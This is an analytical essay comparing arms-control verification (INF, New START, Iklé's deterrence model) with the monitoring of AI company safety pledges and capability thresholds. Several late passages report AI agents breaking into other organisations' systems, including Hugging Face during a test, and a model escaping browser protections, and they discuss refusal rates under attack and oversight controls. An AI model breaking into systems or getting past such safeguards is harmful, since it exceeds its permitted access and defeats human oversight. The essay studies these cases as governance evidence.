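Russia denied the violation throughout. It acknowledged that the 9M729 existed only after the United States published its name, and then said the missile could not reach the banned range. Russian officials described it as an improved version of a permitted missile and said its longest flight, in September 2017, had covered less than 480 km. In January 2019 they displayed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés. They said the missile was longer than its predecessor because it carried a bigger warhead and a new guidance system.

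Russia made three accusations of its own. It argued that the target missiles used to test American missile defences were banned weapons, that armed drones counted as cruise missiles, and that the MK-41 launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia had raised the complaints about targets and drones by about 2001, well before the 9M729 dispute, so it didn't invent them in response. The United States rejected all three accusations.

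At a final meeting in January 2019, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the missile and demonstrate its range if the United States showed that the launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. The Americans refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal on 2 February, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

Podvig and Woolf think the American evidence was probably convincing. The United States shared some of it with NATO allies but never released it to Russia or the public, so outsiders have to rely partly on the judgement of allied governments. Secrecy also made the dispute harder to settle, because the two sides never agreed on basic facts, such as whether the missile in the long-range tests was the 9M729.

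### Two disputes that the parties settled

An earlier violation ended differently. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed such radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. American officials raised the matter in the treaty's commission in 1983 and publicly in 1984. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space and accused the United States of building illegal radars in Greenland and Britain. But in 1989 it agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar.

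The radar was easier to argue about than the 9M729 because its location and direction were visible. Three members of Congress visited it in 1987. But the Soviet government also had a strong reason to give way, since American officials had warned that they could hardly conclude START I while the radar stood.

Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, conclude from the INF case that governments should use a treaty's commission early and, where possible, in private, because positions harden once a dispute becomes public. Earlier meetings might well have helped with the 9M729. But the Krasnoyarsk dispute was public for five years and still ended in a Soviet concession, so publicity doesn't always prevent a settlement.

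In another case, the United States chose not to declare a violation. START I prohibited Russia from putting more warheads on an existing type of missile, but in 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24, though the two were essentially identical. The treaty's commission agreed that Russia would mark the new launcher with paint and attach a red box to the missile's container so that inspectors could tell the two missiles apart. Podvig and Woolf argue that the change could count as a militarily significant violation, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise could not have.

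A count of formal disputes would have included none over the RS-24 and several years of dispute over the radar, which had little military value. The count depends on what governments choose to contest as well as on what the other side does. A low count may mean that compliance is good, or that both governments are avoiding disputes to preserve the treaty.

### New START: nine years at full strength, then none

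New START came into force in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each on long-range missiles and bombers. Satellite images can show missile silos and submarines, but not how many warheads a missile carries, so the treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year, some of them to check the warheads on a missile it chose. The two countries also notified each other when they moved or converted weapons, and a joint commission normally met twice a year.

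The United States and Russia made 328 inspections under New START before inspections stopped in March 2020. Each country was allowed 18 a year, or 324 between them over nine years, so both used nearly all of their allowance throughout. They had also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. The State Department found Russia in compliance with New START in every report up to 2020, according to Ford, although Russia was violating the INF Treaty in the same years.

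The two governments agreed to stop the inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2021, while inspections were still paused, the two presidents extended the treaty for five years, the longest extension it allowed. Someone looking only at the number of inspections would have wrongly concluded that the treaty was collapsing.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States broke off talks on strategic stability, which had met three times under President Biden, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The United States still wanted inspections to resume, but in August Russia barred American inspectors from its bases, complaining that Western travel restrictions put its own inspectors at a disadvantage. In November, Lewis and Stein (2022) were still discussing in *New New START or New Finish?* how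 the two countries could restart inspections under pandemic restrictions and during a war. Russia called off a commission meeting in Cairo later that month. On 21 February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to respect its numerical limits. The United States then stopped sending Russia most of its own data and notifications.

### Did falling cooperation give a warning?

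The number of New START inspections stayed at the maximum for nine years, so it could not show whether either side was becoming more or less committed. Inspections then stopped because of COVID-19. The count was already zero when the reason for the halt became political, so it did not reflect this more important change.

Russia's refusal to allow inspections in August 2022 was a clearer signal because the pandemic no longer explained their absence. It gave about six months' warning of the formal suspension. But it came after the invasion of Ukraine and the end of the stability talks, so it mainly reflected a political break that was already public.

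The 2021 extension fixed New START's end date at 5 February 2026, and the treaty allowed no further extension, so its expiry was predictable without any other indicator. It was still uncertain whether a new agreement would replace it. The end of the stability talks in 2022, almost four years before the expiry, was the better indicator of that, because negotiators would probably have used the talks to prepare a successor.

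Meetings became more frequent during the INF dispute because the treaty was in trouble, whereas under New START they stopped for the same reason. When the United States announced its withdrawal from the INF Treaty in 2019, the White House said that more than 30 meetings over nearly six years had failed to change Russia's conduct. The number of meetings is an activity measure and is hard to interpret without knowing why the parties met and whether they settled anything.

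Russia's interest in keeping each treaty was probably a better indicator of the treaty's future. New START limited the American long-range weapons that Russia feared most. The INF Treaty barred Russia from having missiles that China, Iran and Pakistan were free to build, and in 2007 the Russian defence minister told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave for that reason. He said this a year before the first known tests of the 9M729. His statement was weak evidence of cheating, since a government may complain about a treaty and still obey it, but a good reason to watch Russian missile tests more closely.

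### Iklé's question: what happens after detection?

Early knowledge of a violation helps only if someone acts on it. The American strategist Fred Iklé made this argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) quotes and reassesses in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* Iklé thought the arms control debate put too much stress on catching violators, because a government that expects to be caught will still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

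A simple inequality expresses the idea. Cheating pays when

*G* > *d* × *r* × *L*,

where *G* is the gain from cheating, *d* is the chance of detection, *r* is the chance that others respond once they detect it, and *L* is what the response costs the cheater. Suppose the gain is 10 and the cost 40. Cheating then pays unless *d* × *r* is at least 0.25. Inspectors who catch 90% of violations don't deter a cheater who expects a response only 20% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.2 is 0.18. Inspectors who catch only half do deter one who expects a response 60% of the time, because 0.5 × 0.6 is 0.30.

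Iklé also distinguished restorative from punitive responses. A restorative response returns both sides to the military position they would have had without the treaty. At best it takes away what the cheater gained, so *L* equals *G*, and the cheater can expect to gain unless both detection and response are certain. Iklé described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive response leaves the cheater worse off than before, for example through a military buildup, but it costs the injured country more money and risks an arms race. Iklé doubted that governments would accept the expense and the risk, especially when a firm response might endanger policies they cared about more.

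The INF dispute fits this argument well. The United States detected the violation and accused Russia publicly, but Russia still deployed the missile more than two years later. The eventual response was mainly restorative. By leaving the treaty, the United States regained the right to build such missiles, but so did Russia, which had disliked the ban for years. Coats believed Russia had wanted to keep the United States bound by the treaty while quietly building its own force. The United States had also begun economic measures and research on its own missile in December 2017, but by then the 9M729 was already in service. In June 2019 NATO's defence ministers said they did not intend to put new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe, which lowered the risk of an arms race but also reduced the penalty Russia could expect.

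The Krasnoyarsk radar case also supports Iklé. Koch and colleagues conclude that the Soviet leaders expected detection but thought they could tolerate the American response. They conceded once the radar threatened a treaty they wanted. The change of leadership in Moscow also mattered, so American firmness was not the only cause. Successful deterrence leaves no dispute to study, so it is missing from cases like this one.

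Iklé's argument explains less about New START. Russia announced its suspension, so detection was certain. The United States responded with matching measures, which did not bring Russia back, much as Iklé would have expected. But the treaty's expiry broke no rule, so there was nothing to punish. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington was not interested and said it wanted a better agreement that included China.

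In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), Lewis and Stein discussed a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. In July a Russian diplomat accused the United States of preparing to put stored warheads back on its missiles (Mamrov, *Гатилов*, 2026). On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association found no steps towards new limits in their joint statement. China has little reason to accept limits yet, because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000 (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

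Loading stored warheads onto existing missiles would be one of the fastest ways for either country to expand its deployed force, and it is what New START's inspectors were best placed to detect. Without inspectors, each government has to rely on its own intelligence. The United States did so at Kapustin Yar, and it took three years to work out what Russia was testing there.

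## AI policy: counting laws, signatures and kept promises

Outsiders have had to judge AI governance mainly from public documents, because no treaty lets inspectors into AI companies the way New START let them onto missile bases. Counting those documents is the easiest way to use them.

### Laws and strategies

Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) publishes a yearly AI Index that counts national AI strategies, laws and regulations. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts 59 new AI-related regulations from American federal agencies in 2024, up from 25 in 2023. To count laws, researchers search legislatures' websites for terms such as "machine learning", then check the texts with AI software and by hand. Each law counts once, however many AI provisions it contains, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since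 2016, as of 2025* (2026), which republishes the totals for the G20 countries.

Several other projects collect similar information. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of national AI policies. The AGILE Index scores 40 countries on 43 indicators, which cover the development of AI as well as its governance. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), also from Stanford, has six indicators for policy and public engagement. Three are about social media, and the other three are whether a country has a national AI strategy, how many AI laws it has passed and how often its legislators mention AI. A country could raise its score a little if its legislators talked about AI more.

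These counts measure output, meaning the rules a government has produced. Critics object that they show how much governance there is but not its effect, and the people who compile the counts largely agree. Our World in Data warns that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) uses 37 indicators covering government policy, the work of civil society groups, and conditions that support good governance. Its methodology, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), states that the index does not directly assess whether policies achieve their aims or how AI affects people's rights.

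The number of AI laws passed can be a poor guide to the direction of policy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a shift towards deregulation in US federal policy while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills. A cumulative total is even less informative about such a shift because it can't fall. If a legislature repealed half of its AI laws, the number it had passed since 2016 would stay the same.

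The counts are still useful when they are low. A country with no rules on AI has nothing to enforce, so a change from no laws to one is more informative than a change from fifty to sixty. The counts are also easy to collect, and anyone can check them.

### The White House pledges of 2023

Counting kept promises measures behaviour more directly than counting laws or signatures. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the next year. The commitments included attacking their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protecting unreleased models from theft and reporting publicly on what their models could do. The White House created no mechanism to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

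*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies. For each indicator, a company got one point if the researchers found enough public evidence and zero if they didn't. Two researchers separately judged each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

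The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. Some of the promises were much easier to keep than others:

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
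| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Tests its models for every type of risk named in the pledges | 2 |
| Gives its trust and safety team real resources or authority | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Supports efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The two indicators that all 16 companies met, describing what their models can do and joining a forum, show little about restraint. Companies have a commercial reason to describe their models' abilities. They earned the forum point by joining a consortium run by a US government institute, and the researchers found no clear sign that members told each other about risks there.

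The highest average for any commitment, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them. But eight companies made no audio or image models and got full marks because they had nothing to label. Without those 32 points, the overall average falls from 53% to 50%. Removing the two indicators that every company met lowers it to about 46%.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of them scored zero. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was also low, at 34%, although a company that wants such reports has good reason to advertise its rewards.

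A zero for security is hard to interpret. A company may protect its weights well and say nothing, since details could help a thief. Others had little to protect, because some of the 16 hardly develop models at all and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores reflect what companies disclose, so a company may have kept promises without publishing any evidence. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have revealed more without much danger.

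The scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company also did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Even an accurate score would not show whether the pledges changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. This is the selection problem that von Stein found among countries joining the International Monetary Fund's payments rules. Testing the pledges would require a record of what each company did before signing, which nobody collected. Wang and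 colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment, for example after six months, and explain what they did differently because of it.

### Seoul: a promise with a deadline

The next set of pledges was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025). Others signed later, and *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (Montreal AI Ethics Institute) gives a total of 20.

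About a month after the deadline, at least 11 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a research organisation that tests AI models. Three of those frameworks can't be credited to the pledge because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released them before the Seoul summit, with Anthropic's dating from September 2023. Several others, including those of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, appeared in the last days before the deadline. That timing is fairly good evidence that the pledge had some effect, at least on when the companies published.

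It is easy to check whether a framework exists, but harder to judge whether its contents meet the commitment. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to set thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Because each company chooses its own thresholds, it can set them so high that they never interfere with its plans, or raise them if they start to interfere.

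Experts who assess the substance of companies' safety work grade it lower than a list of published documents would suggest. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on safety. In its December 2025 index, none of the eight companies got better than a C+ overall, and none got better than a D for its preparations to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Because these grades depend on the experts' judgement, they are harder to reproduce than a yes-or-no score, but companies can less easily improve them just by publishing a document.

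### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

When a promise has not yet required any sacrifice, keeping it is weak evidence that it will hold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 contained an unusually demanding promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require, and it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic could not break that promise until the condition arose, so for more than two years a clean record revealed little about whether the company would pause if it did.

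On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version and removed the commitment. Its main reason was competition. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, which "could result in a world that is less safe" (Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic also told Business Insider that effective regulation was lacking, Firstpost reported. A board member described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

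The argument has some merit, because if several companies are only months apart, a pause by one of them delays dangerous AI very little and may give the lead to a less careful rival. But competition was already intense in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise without conditioning it on what others did. The company says it had hoped the industry would come to agree about the risks. In effect, the promise depended on that agreement, and outsiders who relied on the promise had no way of knowing this.

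Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider safety promises by any AI company worthless. Many of them expect Anthropic to keep making some effort on safety, as long as it doesn't interfere much with business.

Some promises survived, so "worthless" goes too far. The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for a public safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports, and an appendix lists commitments related to competitors. Downs and colleagues would have predicted roughly this outcome. Reporting on risks is far less of a burden for a company than stopping work on its main product, and a shallow promise can survive with weak enforcement. The promise to pause was deep, and its only enforcement was damage to Anthropic's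 reputation.

The change affected neither of the Seoul counts, because Anthropic was still one of the 20 signatories and still had a published framework. The public text of the policy was a much better indicator. Anthropic posts its old and new versions side by side, often with the changes marked, and it issued three more versions between April and May 2026 (Anthropic). The number of revisions shows only that the policy is changing, so somebody has to read each one to see whether the promises have weakened.

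According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. This earlier sign, like the Russian complaints about the INF Treaty in 2007, was a reason to watch the commitment more closely.

The change also raises doubts about the Seoul promise not to develop a model with intolerable risks. A company can keep that promise only if it is willing to stop while others continue, or if it never admits that a risk has crossed its threshold. Anthropic has now given its reasons for not stopping alone, and they apply to most of the other signatories.

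### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. No safety incident prompted the delay.

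Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reported that a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7% of its length. The forecasters think the model slightly underestimates the effect.

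Both assessments can be right, since a delay may erase a good part of one company's lead and still have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Rivals keep working during the delay, and Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can use the six weeks to find improvements for the model they will train in January.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones. The forecasters expect this second step to have a larger effect than postponing a training run, because the wait applies to every new model and the delays add up. They estimate that if the company kept this up throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90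 days for the whole industry. The forecasters estimate that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

All these estimates come from a model of something that has never happened, and the forecasters stress that they are very uncertain. The estimates are still more useful for judging impact than the headline figure of six weeks, which measures how long one activity stopped, much as the number of inspections measures how often inspectors travelled.

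It is also hard to tell how much the delay differed from what Anthropic would have done anyway. Only the company knows when it had planned to start training, and Amodei is the source for both the original date and the reason for changing it. Technical problems or a shortage of computing power could also delay a training run. Anthropic did make another sacrifice, however. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to safety work.

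Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. They could check whether a run was scheduled for November and which security or alignment standard the company had not met. The most informative evidence would come in January. If the security work is unfinished then, a further delay would show that the standard is constraining the company, whereas starting on schedule would show that Anthropic had only moved the start date.

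Amodei has not returned to the old promise. He still considers a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic's most visible act of restraint came after it had given up its strongest promise to show restraint, which complicates judging companies by their pledges.

### The White House accord of September 2026

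On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord on AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now represented by SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 pledges, did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling the companies to police themselves.

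webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company must have internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and stop those models from breaking into computer systems. An internal team must check that the controls work, an outside auditor must check them independently, and a committee of independent board members must oversee the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

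The signatories set no deadlines at first. On 3 December 2026 they met the administration's AI task force and agreed to five, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are still voluntary. The first two columns below give the deadlines and commitments, and the others suggest what would show whether each commitment constrains the signatories or only produces paperwork.

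| Deadline | Commitment | Paperwork alone | Evidence of constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The company announces a team | The team delays or stops a model that managers wanted to use |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The two sides sign a contract | The auditor chooses what to test and can publish failures |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls | The company publishes a timetable | A launch slips because a control is not ready |
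| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The company writes them down | A model fails the standards and the company holds it back |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | The committee meets | The committee orders a costly change and checks that it happened |

The dates are an improvement on the 2023 pledges, which had neither deadlines nor anyone to follow them up. By early January outsiders will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. But a missed deadline would be more informative than a met one, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a company is serious about the accord or is only going through the motions. Suppose also that a serious company would hire an auditor on time with a probability of 95%, and an unserious one with a probability of 80%, since hiring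 an auditor is fairly cheap. If the company meets the deadline, the chance that it is serious rises only from 50% to 54%:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54.

If it misses the deadline, the chance falls to 20%, or 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20).

Unlike paperwork, restraint is stronger evidence when it happens than when it doesn't. If a serious company would hold back an important model because of an audit in 30% of years, and an unserious one in 3%, seeing this happen once would raise the chance that the company is serious from 50% to 91%. A year without it would lower the chance only to 42%, because even a serious company may have no reason to hold a model back that year. These probabilities are invented, but the pattern holds whenever paperwork is easy for everyone and restraint is rare among unserious companies.

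A company could also fake restraint, for example by publicly holding back a model it had never intended to release. Outsiders would therefore need to know what the company had planned before the audit, which is another reason to give auditors access to internal schedules.

In the study of the 2023 pledges, only Google and Inflection had published enough to show that their trust and safety teams had real resources or authority. The accord again asks companies to "empower" an internal team, and a company can announce one in a day. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers, and that executives had dismissed those concerns. If that is right, OpenAI, like BP at Texas City, had people who saw the danger but lacked the power to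 make managers act.

An outside auditor helps only if it is independent of the company that pays it. The private societies that certified oil tankers also depended on the companies they checked, and some cut corners to win business. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that nobody will trust the six companies if they define safety, decide what to measure and judge their own results. He thinks self-regulation can work, as it does for American stockbrokers, whose regulatory body has thousands of members and an independent board that includes public-interest directors. For AI, he wants a national laboratory or similar centre to help decide what the companies measure, and civil society groups to name the harms that worry them most.

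Auditors could make their work easier to judge by publishing how many problems they found, how serious these were and how many the company had fixed by the agreed date. They would also have to check the fixes, since staff at the Texas City refinery ticked off safety checks they had not done. Auditors could publish these totals even though some findings, especially about the security of model weights, would have to stay secret.

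The companies have not agreed on when the auditors must finish, so a company could meet all five deadlines before its auditor had tested any controls. A date for the first audit results would give outsiders more to check than any of those five deadlines.

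## Capability tests as early warnings in AI safety frameworks

The outside auditors whom the six companies promised to hire will depend heavily on capability tests, which measure what a model can do, ideally before anyone uses it to cause harm. Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. Most of the 12 company policies covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* work this way.

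### From a named danger to a promised safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a typical sequence. For cyberattacks it runs as follows:

1. OpenAI names the danger. It tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, because each could help to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
2. It sets two thresholds. A model is "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal.
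3. It runs automated tests, each with a score chosen beforehand that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Experts can then examine the model more closely.
4. An internal safety group reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the decision.
5. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development too, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

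Testers try to find the most that a skilled attacker could get out of the model, so they use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the same model. A model can therefore pass its tests, be released, and cross a capability threshold months later without being changed.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds meant to catch a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. This builds on Google DeepMind's (2024) promise, in its first framework, to test often enough to have advance warning. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or change the alert thresholds. It may also change them after a model triggers an alert, if its staff judge that the model is still far from the dangerous level. That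 is reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company changed a threshold for that reason or for its own convenience. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the latest version but objects that the company still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. Its July 2026 policy lists four thresholds, including the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical or biological weapons. But Anthropic states that it cannot specify far in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. Such an argument can draw on more evidence than a test score, but it leaves outsiders without an agreed test result that would serve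 as a warning.

Anthropic's experience helps explain the change. In February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It has since redefined the threshold twice, in April and July.

The European Union makes some of this sequence a legal duty. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. A code of practice finished in July 2025 sets out how developers can comply (Mehta 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets these requirements. Unlike its Preparedness Framework, it depends on legal thresholds for computing power. Developers know roughly how much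 computing power a model will take before training starts, so these thresholds give an earlier signal than any test. The signal is crude because more efficient methods let developers build a more capable model with the same computing power.

### Measuring the danger and measuring the protection

A capability score measures how dangerous a model could be without safeguards, not whether the safeguards work. SaferAI, a non-profit, uses separate indicators for the two in its 2025 AI risk-management framework. OpenAI similarly prepares two internal documents: a Capabilities Report, which gives the test results, and a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that it works and the remaining risk. Google DeepMind likewise assesses "inherent" risk before safeguards and "residual" risk after them.

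OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives both kinds of indicator for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026. The risk indicators rose sharply. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. When experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, it broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

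The safeguard indicators improved too. In tests where people used tricks to get help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by almost four fifths. But an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts each had an independent 91.5% chance of refusal, the chance that at least one would succeed is

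1 − 0.915^10 = 0.59.

Attempts by one person are not really independent. OpenAI also has defences besides refusals, including separate programs that scan for misuse and limits on who can use the most advanced cyber abilities, so the refusal rate measures only one layer. A better indicator of the whole system would be how often skilled testers get past every layer and obtain something useful for an attack.

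### How much warning the tests gave for Astra

OpenAI's announcements make it possible to compare lead time with response time:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases the first model that it treats as High for cybersecurity |
| 7 August | It announces that it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 18 August | It reports a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
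| 28 August | It restarts a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | It concludes that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | It releases Astra |

The first sign of a Critical model came only about six months after the first High model. OpenAI then took 27 days to get from that sign to the release. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the company's first steps, including isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and monitoring of all of Astra's tool use. OpenAI could move this fast partly because it was extending safeguards it had already built for High models.

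The tests were a leading indicator for the public release, and OpenAI acted on the warning. They gave much less notice inside the company. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, partly to prevent the company from having such a model before the safeguards are ready. Astra already existed, and probably already had the abilities, when the tests produced a warning, so the warning came too late to be a leading indicator of that failure.

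OpenAI was also less prepared than it had planned. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days after the alarm, it acknowledged that it needed an approach beyond the current framework. Some work on Astra continued under the stricter controls while the rest stopped. The promise to halt development applied to Critical models, and until 1 September OpenAI had said only that it could not rule that level out. A company that wants its halt to work as an early response should tie it to the first credible alarm rather than to the model's final classification.

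OpenAI began the two-week pause for a different reason, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical, its highest threshold, so a model below that threshold was capable of a serious break-in.

OpenAI's framework uses the terms "leading" and "lagging" for its two indicators of AI self-improvement, and a model is Critical if it meets either one. The leading indicator is that the model works as a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, sustained for several months. Three months at that pace would bring about three new generations, or as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 rate, before OpenAI could be confident that the lagging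 indicator had been met. The leading indicator could be met much earlier, but it is easier to dispute because people can disagree about what counts as superhuman research.

### What faster progress does to a safety margin

A developer has to start work on safeguards before it needs them, so it relies on forecasts of when a model will reach each threshold. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median forecasts in a survey with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. For a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

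Of these tests, Cybench comes closest to measuring a dangerous ability, though no benchmark score measures danger directly. A developer who had scheduled cybersecurity safeguards by the median forecast would probably have had less time than planned.

The effect on a margin set in months is simple. If progress is *k* times as fast as planned, a margin of *M* months lasts only *M*/*k* months, so it is long enough only if

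*M* / *k* > response time.

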